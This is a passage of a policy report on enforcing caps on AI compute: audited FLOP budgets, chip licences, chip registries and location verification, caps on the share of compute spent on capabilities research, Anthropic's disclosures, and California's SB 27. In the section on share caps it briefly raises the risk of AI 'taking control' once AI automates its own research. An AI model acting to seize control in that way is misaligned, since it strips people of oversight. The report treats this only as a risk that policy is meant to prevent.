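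### Accounting at declared data centres

Until such chips are common, a regulator could send inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which companies declare their large clusters and what they used them for, and a verifier checks the declarations. For a FLOP cap, an audit would have to establish that the declared total is right, that the company used the operations only for permitted purposes, and that it left nothing out.

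To check the declared total, the auditor could rerun small parts of a training run on a trusted cluster and compare the results with the company's saved records. If they match, the auditor can calculate the number of operations from the model, data and code. To check that the uses were permitted, the auditor would have to test the same material, which contains the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on computers that both sides have secured, with automated tests that reveal little more than whether the company complied.

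Finding omissions is harder. The auditor has to compare what the chips could have done with what the company says they did, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The simplest method is to measure how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters on the servers, and calculate how many of those hours the declared jobs account for.

A developer with a budget of 10^25 FLOP a quarter might run 3,000 H100s for 90 days, or 6.48 million chip-hours, and declare 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for only 5.06 million chip-hours. The other 1.42 million, or 22% of the total, would have been enough for another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the developer 15% over its budget. But if the chips ran at 39% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all the chip-hours and the developer did nothing wrong.

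The auditor can't assume a lower utilisation, because an efficient developer could then hide extra work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice and helping honest companies reach it.

The auditor could also estimate operations from the electricity the chips use, but the energy per operation depends on the number format, the amount of data the chip moves and the cooling. When Meta trained Llama 3, its chips' output varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Another method is to check for the patterns of power use and data traffic that each declared job should produce, but a developer might be able to make a secret job look like a declared one.

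Employees could reveal violations that instruments don't detect. Large AI projects often involve hundreds of people, and an auditor could interview some of them privately and reward whistleblowers. This needs no new technology, but it may fail if the company tells only a few loyal employees about the secret work.

A company that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If an audit would detect a false total or a prohibited use 90% of the time but an omission only 30% of the time, the company would choose the omission and have a 70% chance of going undetected. The audit must also cover data centres that the company never declared, which are a problem for hardware caps too.

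Unlike a licence, an audit doesn't stop an overrun while it is happening. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares limits built into chips to an employer withholding tax from wages, and audits to a tax office checking accounts later. With quarterly audits, a developer that exceeded its budget in January might face no consequences until April or later. More frequent audits would catch it sooner, but Baker and colleagues expect costs to rise roughly in proportion.

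Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable, so inspectors could start visiting data centres now. The instruments for compute accounting still need research, and Baker and colleagues think companies could probably get round them until that work is done. Their system is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and would be far too expensive for a research group with one H100 and a budget of 10^21 FLOP a month.

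### Resetting the budget by date or after an audit

Barnett suggests two ways to renew a FLOP budget. The regulator could reset it at regular intervals, or only after an audit confirms that the actor wasn't using its FLOP for prohibited activities. He doesn't discuss how either rule would work in practice, and the same budget of 10^25 FLOP a quarter illustrates the problems with each.

A training run might use 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady pace from mid-February to mid-May. Half falls in each quarter, within the quarterly budget of 10^25 FLOP, so a reset on 1 April lets the developer finish without a break. A developer with enough chips could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP within a couple of weeks by using one full budget in late March and another in early April. To prevent this, a regulator could limit the total for any 90 consecutive days, which would stretch the steady run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to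 at least 144 days.

With an audit-based reset, the same developer would enter April with 2 × 10^24 FLOP left, enough for about 11 days. If the audit took six weeks, the run would then stop for about a month. The developer could save its progress and resume later, but until then it couldn't use its chips for work that counts toward the cap. The regulator benefits because an auditor could examine a half-trained model and refuse to let the developer finish it.

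Unused budget causes problems whether it expires or carries over. If it expires at the reset, developers have a reason to run low-value experiments in the last week, much as government departments spend leftover money at the end of the year. If it all carries over, a developer that saves for three years could perform 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a single run. Letting developers carry over a small share, perhaps 10%, would reduce the waste without allowing such a large run.

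An audit-based reset also makes the cap depend on how fast the auditors work. A developer that uses up its budget in 13 weeks and then waits six weeks for its audit gets about 2.7 budgets a year, instead of the four it would get without the wait. A shortage of auditors could therefore make the cap about a third stricter. Fast audits could loosen it. A developer that used up its budget in one week and passed a two-week audit would get 17 budgets a year, so the rule also needs a minimum time between resets.

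One solution is to audit each quarter during the next one. From April to June, while the developer used its second budget, auditors would check its compute use from January to March, and the result would decide whether it got a third budget on 1 July. Honest developers would rarely have to wait, but a developer that broke the rules in January could continue until the end of June.

Sometimes the auditor can't reach a verdict, as with the developer that left 22% of its chip-hours unexplained. A date-based reset would renew the budget anyway, whereas a strict audit-based reset would stop the developer even though it might be innocent. Baker and colleagues list a series of steps for ambiguous findings. The auditor can ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious activity more closely, use more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, demand that the company turn off its clusters during the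 investigation.

Those steps could take months, so the regulator needs an interim rule. It could renew the budget but hold back the disputed amount. The developer would get 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the next quarter, and the other 2.5 × 10^24 once it had explained the missing hours. Even if it had done secret work, its total for the two quarters would be within two ordinary budgets. This seems fairer than either of Barnett's rules alone, although it would be too lenient if the auditor suspected one very dangerous training run instead of a modest overrun.

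### Using licences to renew the budget

Licences that expire after a set number of operations would combine metering and renewal. The regulator would issue licences covering the new budget, and the chips would count down as they ran. The developer would have to ask for more licences before the count reached zero, and the chips would stop if the regulator didn't issue them.

The regulator could divide each quarter's budget into 13 weekly batches of about 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. If an auditor found a violation, the regulator could withhold the next batch, and the developer would have at most a week's operations left instead of a whole quarter's. This works only if the developer hasn't saved up licences. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators issue new licences only after receiving signed reports from the chips showing that the old ones have been used.

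If the chips counted FLOP instead of cycles, the same reports would give the auditor the total FLOP. The auditor wouldn't have to guess the utilisation, and the 22% of unexplained hours in the earlier example would no longer be ambiguous. The auditor would still have to check what the developer used the operations for, and whether it had any chips without the licensing system.

A licence measured only in operations has no expiry date. If a developer uses half of its licences by 31 March, the other half will still work in April, so unused budget carries over. To prevent that, the regulator would have to add an expiry date and give the chip a clock that its owner can't turn back.

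The automatic stop could also harm developers that follow the rules. A broken connection or a delay at the regulator could halt a training run, or shut down a service running on the same chips. Petrie suggests making licences last for several days and arranging backup ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or physically carrying the files. But a longer licence lets a developer run more operations after the regulator has decided to stop it.

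Ansari thinks the main objection to switching off chips remotely is political, because many countries would refuse to give a foreign authority that power. An international agreement could require several regulators to sign each licence. If all of them had to sign, any one could block another country's budget by refusing. Petrie mentions a two-thirds rule, under which no single government in a group of four or more could issue or block licences.

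## Enforcing a hardware cap

To enforce a hardware cap, a regulator only needs to know who has which chips. Much like a car registry, it can track each chip from the factory through every change of owner until the chip is destroyed.

### From factory to scrapyard

A chip factory cuts processors out of silicon wafers, tests them and, in a step called advanced packaging, mounts the good ones beside stacks of memory. Each step leaves records that an inspector can compare. An H100, for example, has one processor and five working stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered five million stacks for H100s and the packaging plant reported 900,000 finished chips, the inspector would ask what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. Some may have gone into chips that failed their tests, and the plant would have to show the inspector those chips.

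Few companies would have to disclose their records. TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors and also dominates packaging, for which Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production at the known factories. This would need the cooperation of the countries that host them, including China, where SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei. Only three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections at chip factories.

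Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations. For a hardware cap, the registry would need to list each chip's serial number, type, peak speed, location, owner and, if different, operator. A label is easy to copy, so each chip should also hold a secret key to sign messages with, as the H100 already does.

A regulator can apply the cap when a chip is sold. The seller looks up the buyer in the registry, which adds the new chip's speed to the buyer's total and blocks the transfer if the result is over the limit. Suppose a laboratory under Barnett's example cap of 5,000 TFLOP/s has three H100s and six A100s, which total 4,839 TFLOP/s. Another A100 would bring the total to 5,151, so the seller couldn't deliver it until the laboratory gave up one of its chips.

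The registry can handle resale the same way, as long as it lowers the seller's total only when it raises the buyer's. Otherwise chips could drop out of the registry between owners, especially if they pass through a broker or a bankruptcy. A chip should leave the registry permanently only after someone the regulator trusts has seen it destroyed. Scrapping the circuit board isn't enough, because a repair shop can sometimes move a working processor to a new board.

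Inspectors check that the chips are where the registry lists them. They can check a sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the 10,000 chips registered at a data centre are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

An owner who breaks the cap probably keeps the extra chips in another building, where inspectors won't count them. But if the production records are complete, each extra chip is recorded under another owner and will be missing when inspectors count that owner's chips. Inspectors can therefore learn that hidden chips exist, and who last had them, by checking the sites they already know about.

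### Locating a chip by signal delay

Between inspections, a regulator can check on a chip from a distance. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne examined how in a 2024 report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The usual method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose location the regulator knows, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
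3. The server checks the signature and the time the reply took.
4. Half that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance the chip could be from the server.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. A cautious regulator would use 150 km, because a radio link can carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. Each reply places the chip within a circle around a landmark, and replies to several landmarks narrow its location to the area where the circles overlap.

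The owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive early. The random number prevents the chip from preparing its answer in advance. If a smuggler took a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre, while those from a chip still in Singapore might take one or two. The best way to cheat is to extract the secret key and put it on a computer near the server, so the method is only as secure as the chip's protection of that key.

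Routers and indirect cable routes also slow the replies, so chips look farther away than they are. The think tank CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to rule out a chip's move from Singapore to China, but not to Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait.

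A worse problem for a hardware cap is that control of a chip can pass to someone else without the chip moving. Signal delay can't show whether a chip is held by a company or its neighbour, or whether the owner has lent it to someone down the corridor. It can support a registry of owners, but somebody still has to check who controls the chips.

A chip that doesn't reply may have been smuggled, or its owner may have switched it off or lost the network connection. The regulator would need a deadline after which it treats the chip as missing and sends an inspector.

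### Nvidia's tracking tool and the Chip Security Act

Export controls already depend on where chips go after they are sold, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check this. That began to change in late 2026.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The tool combines data from the servers with signal delays and covers more than 100,000 chips, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026).

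This is progress for a technology that was mostly a policy proposal two years earlier. But 100,000 chips is only about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement. The requirement also leaves out American companies, which a hardware cap would have to cover first. And the data go to Nvidia, which has an interest in selling more chips.

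Congress may soon require chip tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes his account easier to believe.

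On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill.

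An earlier draft shows how the tracking might work. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed giving the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism could be:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- statements from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips
- location checks by signal delay
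- anything else that gives the Secretary enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects to similar wording in the March version. Any one of these mechanisms is enough, and the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner might know when to move chips before the auditors arrive. Rehman prefers random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. That seems right, and it matters even more for a cap, since extra chips are much easier to move for a day than a whole data centre.

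For enforcing a hardware cap, the most useful part of Huizenga's draft is a provision that allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user. The department could demand the necessary information from companies that design, make, sell or distribute the chips. This would amount to a chip registry, but it would exclude chips inside the United States, as well as gaming cards and anything else not designed or marketed for data centres. The draft also does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches or changes to the hardware, so the record would help the department find a missing chip but not disable it. Even if the final law keeps this wording, capping American developers would require another law.

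The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill's extra work would take only ten employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031. But that estimate mainly covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress. Visiting thousands of small laboratories to count their chips would need a much larger staff.

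### Finding chips outside the registry

A registry that starts at the factory covers only new chips, and millions of others are already in use. In a July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten ask what it would take to control all of them. They start from the principle that computing power must be supervised wherever anyone has enough of it to break an agreement. They divide the task into three sub-problems and examine how each changes as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

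| Sub-problem | Solved when | Last resort | As a violation needs fewer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from control | No supervised site breaks the agreement | Cut the power to the whole site | Still solvable, but costs rise because more sites need supervision |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | Every relevant new chip goes to a supervised site | Halt chip production | Chip tracking still works, though secret factories eventually become feasible |
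| Detecting hidden capacity | No site large enough for a violation stays unknown | None given | Becomes intractable |

To prevent escape, existing treaty proposals would require chips to be gathered at sites with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and instruments that monitor power and network traffic. A simple hardware cap needs much less of this, because owners may run anything on their registered chips. Supervisors only have to check that chips aren't moved to someone else's building. The other two sub-problems remain, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the proposals address them less.

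If governments track every new chip, they have to find the hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's public data to estimate how many chips might be hidden. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are in China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

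A government may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites with just 15% of the chips, although Epoch looked only for large sites. A government could find more by using building permits, sales records and informants, but small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

Searching from above works well for large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW of electricity and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery. It can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, where such equipment looks out of place. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

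A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled machinery like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with what looks like ordinary air conditioning. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside, and a government can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records have the same problem. A steady load of 10 MW stands out to a power company, but it could come from a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that officials have identified in the United States. A load of 100 kW, enough for 100 H100-equivalents, is normal for millions of American businesses. Owners can also generate their own power. Ansari adds that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for recognising AI training from its power use.

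Other methods are of limited help. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network, so outsiders can't see it. Instruments that pick up vibration from fans and compressors have to be near the building, so they are useful for confirming suspicions about a site but not for searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, and that detection gets much harder below that size. But they can't rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner deliberately hides it.

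The paper acknowledges how uncertain this is. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study that used public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The paper examines deliberate concealment only briefly. It is a broad overview that leaves the details of each solution to others, and it covers technical feasibility, although legal, commercial or sovereignty disputes could stop inspections first. It also doesn't work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how to respond to a violation. Gaming cards and general-purpose processors are outside its scope. Better evidence could easily change the 10,000 figure severalfold in either direction, but a strict hardware cap concerns holdings about a thousand times smaller.

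### Caps of five or eight chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about 1 kW per chip, so five H100s use about 5 kW. A standard Nvidia server has eight, which use about 8 kW, slightly more than a typical home charger for an electric car. They would fit in a well-ventilated cupboard, and neither a satellite nor a power company would find them.

A cap this strict therefore depends almost entirely on sales records and the registry. If a million existing H100s have no known owner, they could supply 100,000 laboratories with ten each, twice what a five-chip cap allows. The registry would have to begin with owners declaring every chip already in use, and they would need a reason to do so. The regulator could restrict repairs, software updates and legal resale to registered chips, and reward employees who report hidden ones.

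Koopmanschap and Barten argue that controls on acquisition don't stop working at any particular cluster size, though they accept that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier when a violation needs fewer. That exception is important for a cap of five chips, because a thief needs only one eight-chip server. The registry would show that the chips were missing and who last had them, but investigators might be unable to trace them further.

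How much cheating matters depends on what the cap is for. If the purpose is to slow research generally, some cheating is acceptable as long as most owners comply. A laboratory with ten H100s instead of five can do its experiments twice as fast, but that hardly affects the field as a whole. If a single hidden laboratory with ten chips could do something catastrophic, no registry is likely to be good enough.

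### Inventories, swaps and a changing number

A hardware cap has no budget to renew, so the regulator has to schedule its own checks, mainly by repeating an inventory. Each owner would confirm what it has, the chips would sign a report where they can, and inspectors would visit a random selection of sites at short notice. The longer the interval between inventories, the more computing an owner can gain by cheating. Five extra H100s running at 40% utilisation would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in six months. A monthly inventory would cut that to about 5 × 10^21, but the regulator would have to process six times as many reports.

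Failing an inventory doesn't automatically stop an owner from using its chips, whereas having a FLOP budget withheld might. The regulator can block the owner's next purchase, but that is a weak threat if the owner already has enough hardware. Stronger penalties could include fines, seizing chips or, with offline licensing, refusing to renew the chips' licences.

Owners will also want to replace old chips. Suppose a laboratory has 16 A100s, with a total of 4,992 TFLOP/s, and wants an H100. Giving up three A100s would leave it at 5,045, just over the cap, so it has to give up four. If a laboratory may start using the new chip before giving up the old ones, it could use a slow delivery as an excuse to run both for months. A safer rule would have an inspector collect or seal the old chips first, though the owner would lose some time.

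What happens to the old chips depends on whether the government also wants to limit the total stock. If the laboratory sells its four A100s to a university with room under its own cap, both comply, but the amount of hardware in use rises. Requiring owners to destroy a chip for every one they buy would prevent this, but it would waste chips that somebody else could use.

The hardest part of enforcing a hardware cap is revising it. A cap fixed at 5,000 TFLOP/s becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the cap would have to fall to about 1,667 TFLOP/s after one year and 556 after two to have the same effect. A laboratory that started with five H100s could keep one after the first year and none after the second.

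A regulator can tighten a FLOP cap by issuing a smaller budget next time, but lowering a hardware cap means taking away equipment that people bought legally, and they will probably demand compensation or sue. Publishing a schedule of reductions in advance would help because buyers could plan for it, although the schedule would be hard to set because nobody knows how fast training methods will improve. The regulator could also tighten the cap through swaps, for example by requiring owners to give up three units of speed for every two they add, but owners who keep what they have would be unaffected.

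As the cap falls, it also covers more people. Two RTX 4090 gaming cards would exceed a cap of 556 TFLOP/s, so the registry would have to include some gamers' home computers.

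## Share caps: limiting the part of compute spent on AI research

A share cap limits the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to making AI more capable, but the developer can still own any number of chips and run any number of operations. With 100,000 H100s and a 20% cap, a developer could use 20,000 of them for capabilities research. If it bought another 100,000, it could use 40,000. A hardware cap might have forbidden that purchase, and a FLOP cap would have allowed the same number of operations as before.

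Companies would probably find a share cap easier to accept than a FLOP cap on all operations, which would make customers and researchers compete for the same compute budget. Under a share cap, the developer can use the other 80% of its chips to serve customers, so it keeps its revenue and may even increase it. But it can also comply without reducing its research, by using more compute for other work.

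The law would therefore have to define total compute as carefully as it defines research. If idle chips counted, a developer could raise its research allowance by buying cheap old chips and leaving them switched off. A company that rents chips to other firms, as Google does, would get a much larger allowance if those chips counted. A laboratory with no product would have to find another use for four-fifths of its hardware.

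### From job logs to a published percentage

Dean and Larsen want each company to start by logging every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the person responsible, the code and the datasets. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry would link to that agent and to any further jobs or agents that the job launched. An auditor could then trace a training run back to an employee's request to a coding assistant. For customer requests, the log would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange was later used for training. It would also include the text of the exchange, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep it.

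Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training itself, and any in-house use of models to help with these. Chips that are out of action, held in reserve or not yet in service go in a separate category for idle chips.

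The company would then publish the percentages, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute was going to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only 2% was, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

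Finally, an independent auditor would check the figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor has to confirm that the chips it can see did what the company says they did, and that the company isn't using hidden chips. The second task is the same search for hidden hardware that a hardware cap requires, so a share cap needs a reliable chip count even though it doesn't limit the number of chips. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these checks, because a company could break almost any rule by using unmonitored chips.

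Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would work against companies determined to cheat. They worry especially about research done on somebody else's chips and capabilities work classed as something else, since both can happen without an outright lie. They argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If this means six percentage points, a company that reported using 20% of its compute for research could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than the cap allowed. That would be a serious overrun, though still far less research than most developers probably do now.

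Dean and Larsen also want companies to face consequences for misreporting. Companies could first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them into financial disclosures, where false statements bring real liability. Dean and Larsen expect that a chief executive who might be liable would order extensive internal checks.

Their example shows a company that cuts capabilities work from 66% to 20% of its compute.

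| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each use that the cap doesn't restrict grows by a factor of about 2.7. A company with more demand than it can serve would have no trouble with that growth. One with weaker sales might have to cut prices or leave chips idle, so the cap would cost it more.

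### Drawing the line around capabilities work

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, so the percentage of compute spent on capabilities research depends on how that research is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the slowdown should hold even if companies reframe their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition.

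They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, would meet all three requirements. They reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety. They also want outsiders to keep access to the models, since this spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their own definition therefore exempts some work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, but they would drop either exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

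When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, because wrongly excluding a useful project lets progress continue outside the cap, while including a harmless one takes some compute away from the company. They also wouldn't spend much effort on activities that use very little compute. This is sensible when the cap is a percentage, although a small experiment can sometimes produce a valuable idea.

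An earlier proposal avoids most of these judgements by setting minimum shares for other uses. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggested that a developer might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the safety work also improved capabilities. With limited exceptions, the company would have to publish all the code and results from this work, which would discourage it from using its safety compute to get ahead of its competitors. But any capabilities research in the published work would be available to everyone.

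### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published some of the figures needed for a share cap. In September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate a slowdown, it released three sets of measurements, including one of how it divides its compute. Anthropic said it included this set because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

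EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Research carried out by AI took about 12%. Anthropic mentioned limiting the share available to AI research agents as one possible way to slow development, but in July such a limit would have applied only to that 12%.

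Both figures leave out the compute that serves customers. The best source on how compute is split between research and customers is Anthropic's October IPO filing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers. If research took two-thirds, safety work took about 4% of the total. Dean and Larsen's example company also puts 4% of its compute into non-capabilities research, so their "before" figures look realistic for at least one large developer.

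These are Anthropic's own estimates, and a single week may not be typical. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company says it plans to give independent evaluators enough access to its systems and data to monitor figures like these. It also expects the figures to change if developers agree to slow down.

### How much time a share cap buys

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. The intelligence explosion is the point at which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, so they would use the time to establish a more durable policy, such as an international agreement. They published the proposal quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they aren't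 very confident in any of its details.

The delay depends partly on how much research compute contributes to progress. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this estimate is too high. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. Once he accounts for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. He takes this as support for restricting research compute.

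One model he uses, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes the speed of software progress proportional to:

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour stays the same, cutting the share of compute spent on capabilities research from 66% to 20% slows software progress by about 42% in this model, and cutting it to 15% slows progress by about half. Both cuts reduce research compute by more than two-thirds, so progress slows by a much smaller percentage than compute falls. The real slowdown could be larger because AI agents supply some of the labour, and they also run on the restricted compute.

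A share cap also allows more compute for capabilities work as the developer's total compute grows. The following example is not from a published source. Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and uses 660,000 for capabilities work. A 20% cap cuts this to 200,000. If the developer's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's AI computing capacity has grown, it will have 3.3 million H100-equivalents a year later and can again use 660,000 for capabilities work.

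After that first year, the developer would be using nearly 2.2 million H100-equivalents for capabilities work without the cap. For as long as the growth continues, the cap keeps its research compute about a year behind where it would have been. With a 15% cap, the lag is about 15 months.

The leading developers may recover sooner. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold per year. At those rates, Anthropic would regain its old level of research compute in about ten months and OpenAI in about 13, and falling compute prices would shorten both times. Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still had room to grow faster than the total. Once they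 have most of it, they can grow only about as fast as factories make new chips.

To stop research compute from growing, a regulator would have to keep lowering the percentage. With total compute growing 3.3-fold a year, a 20% cap would have to fall to about 6% after one year and below 2% after two. A fixed FLOP cap on research would have the same effect, although better algorithms would still weaken it.

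### SB 27

A share cap could become law in California. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, backed the bill.

The cap would apply to any "very large frontier developer". According to Lifland and colleagues, this means a company that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. The bill doesn't yet specify what percentage of its compute such a company could use for this research. For Dean and Larsen's example company, a 60% cap would change little, while a 15% cap would cut capabilities work by more than three-quarters.

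The bill combines the cap with a "deployment lag". For a set time after last changing a frontier model, a developer could train and test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell access to it, but couldn't use it to automate the developer's own AI research. The bill also leaves the length of the lag blank. Lifland and colleagues like the combination because the cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would matter more once AI does most of the research.

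According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers. The reports would cover what the developers' best models can do and include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work.

The California Office of Emergency Services could change the limits as AI develops. It could restrict research compute, lengthen the wait before developers use new models for research, or require a minimum share of compute for reducing risks. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News,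 reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Quarterly changes are frequent enough to keep up with growing compute. If total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the office would have to lower a 20% cap to about 15% after the first quarter to hold research compute constant.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | The share cap and deployment lag begin |
| July 2027 | The emergency office can start setting other limits |
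| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the monthly reports begins |

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill. He could ask a court to order a company to comply, and seek a fine for each violation of up to $1 million a day or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The bill leaves that percentage blank too. If legislators set it very low, the maximum fine for a single violation that lasted all year could be as little as $365 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

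### The case for the bill

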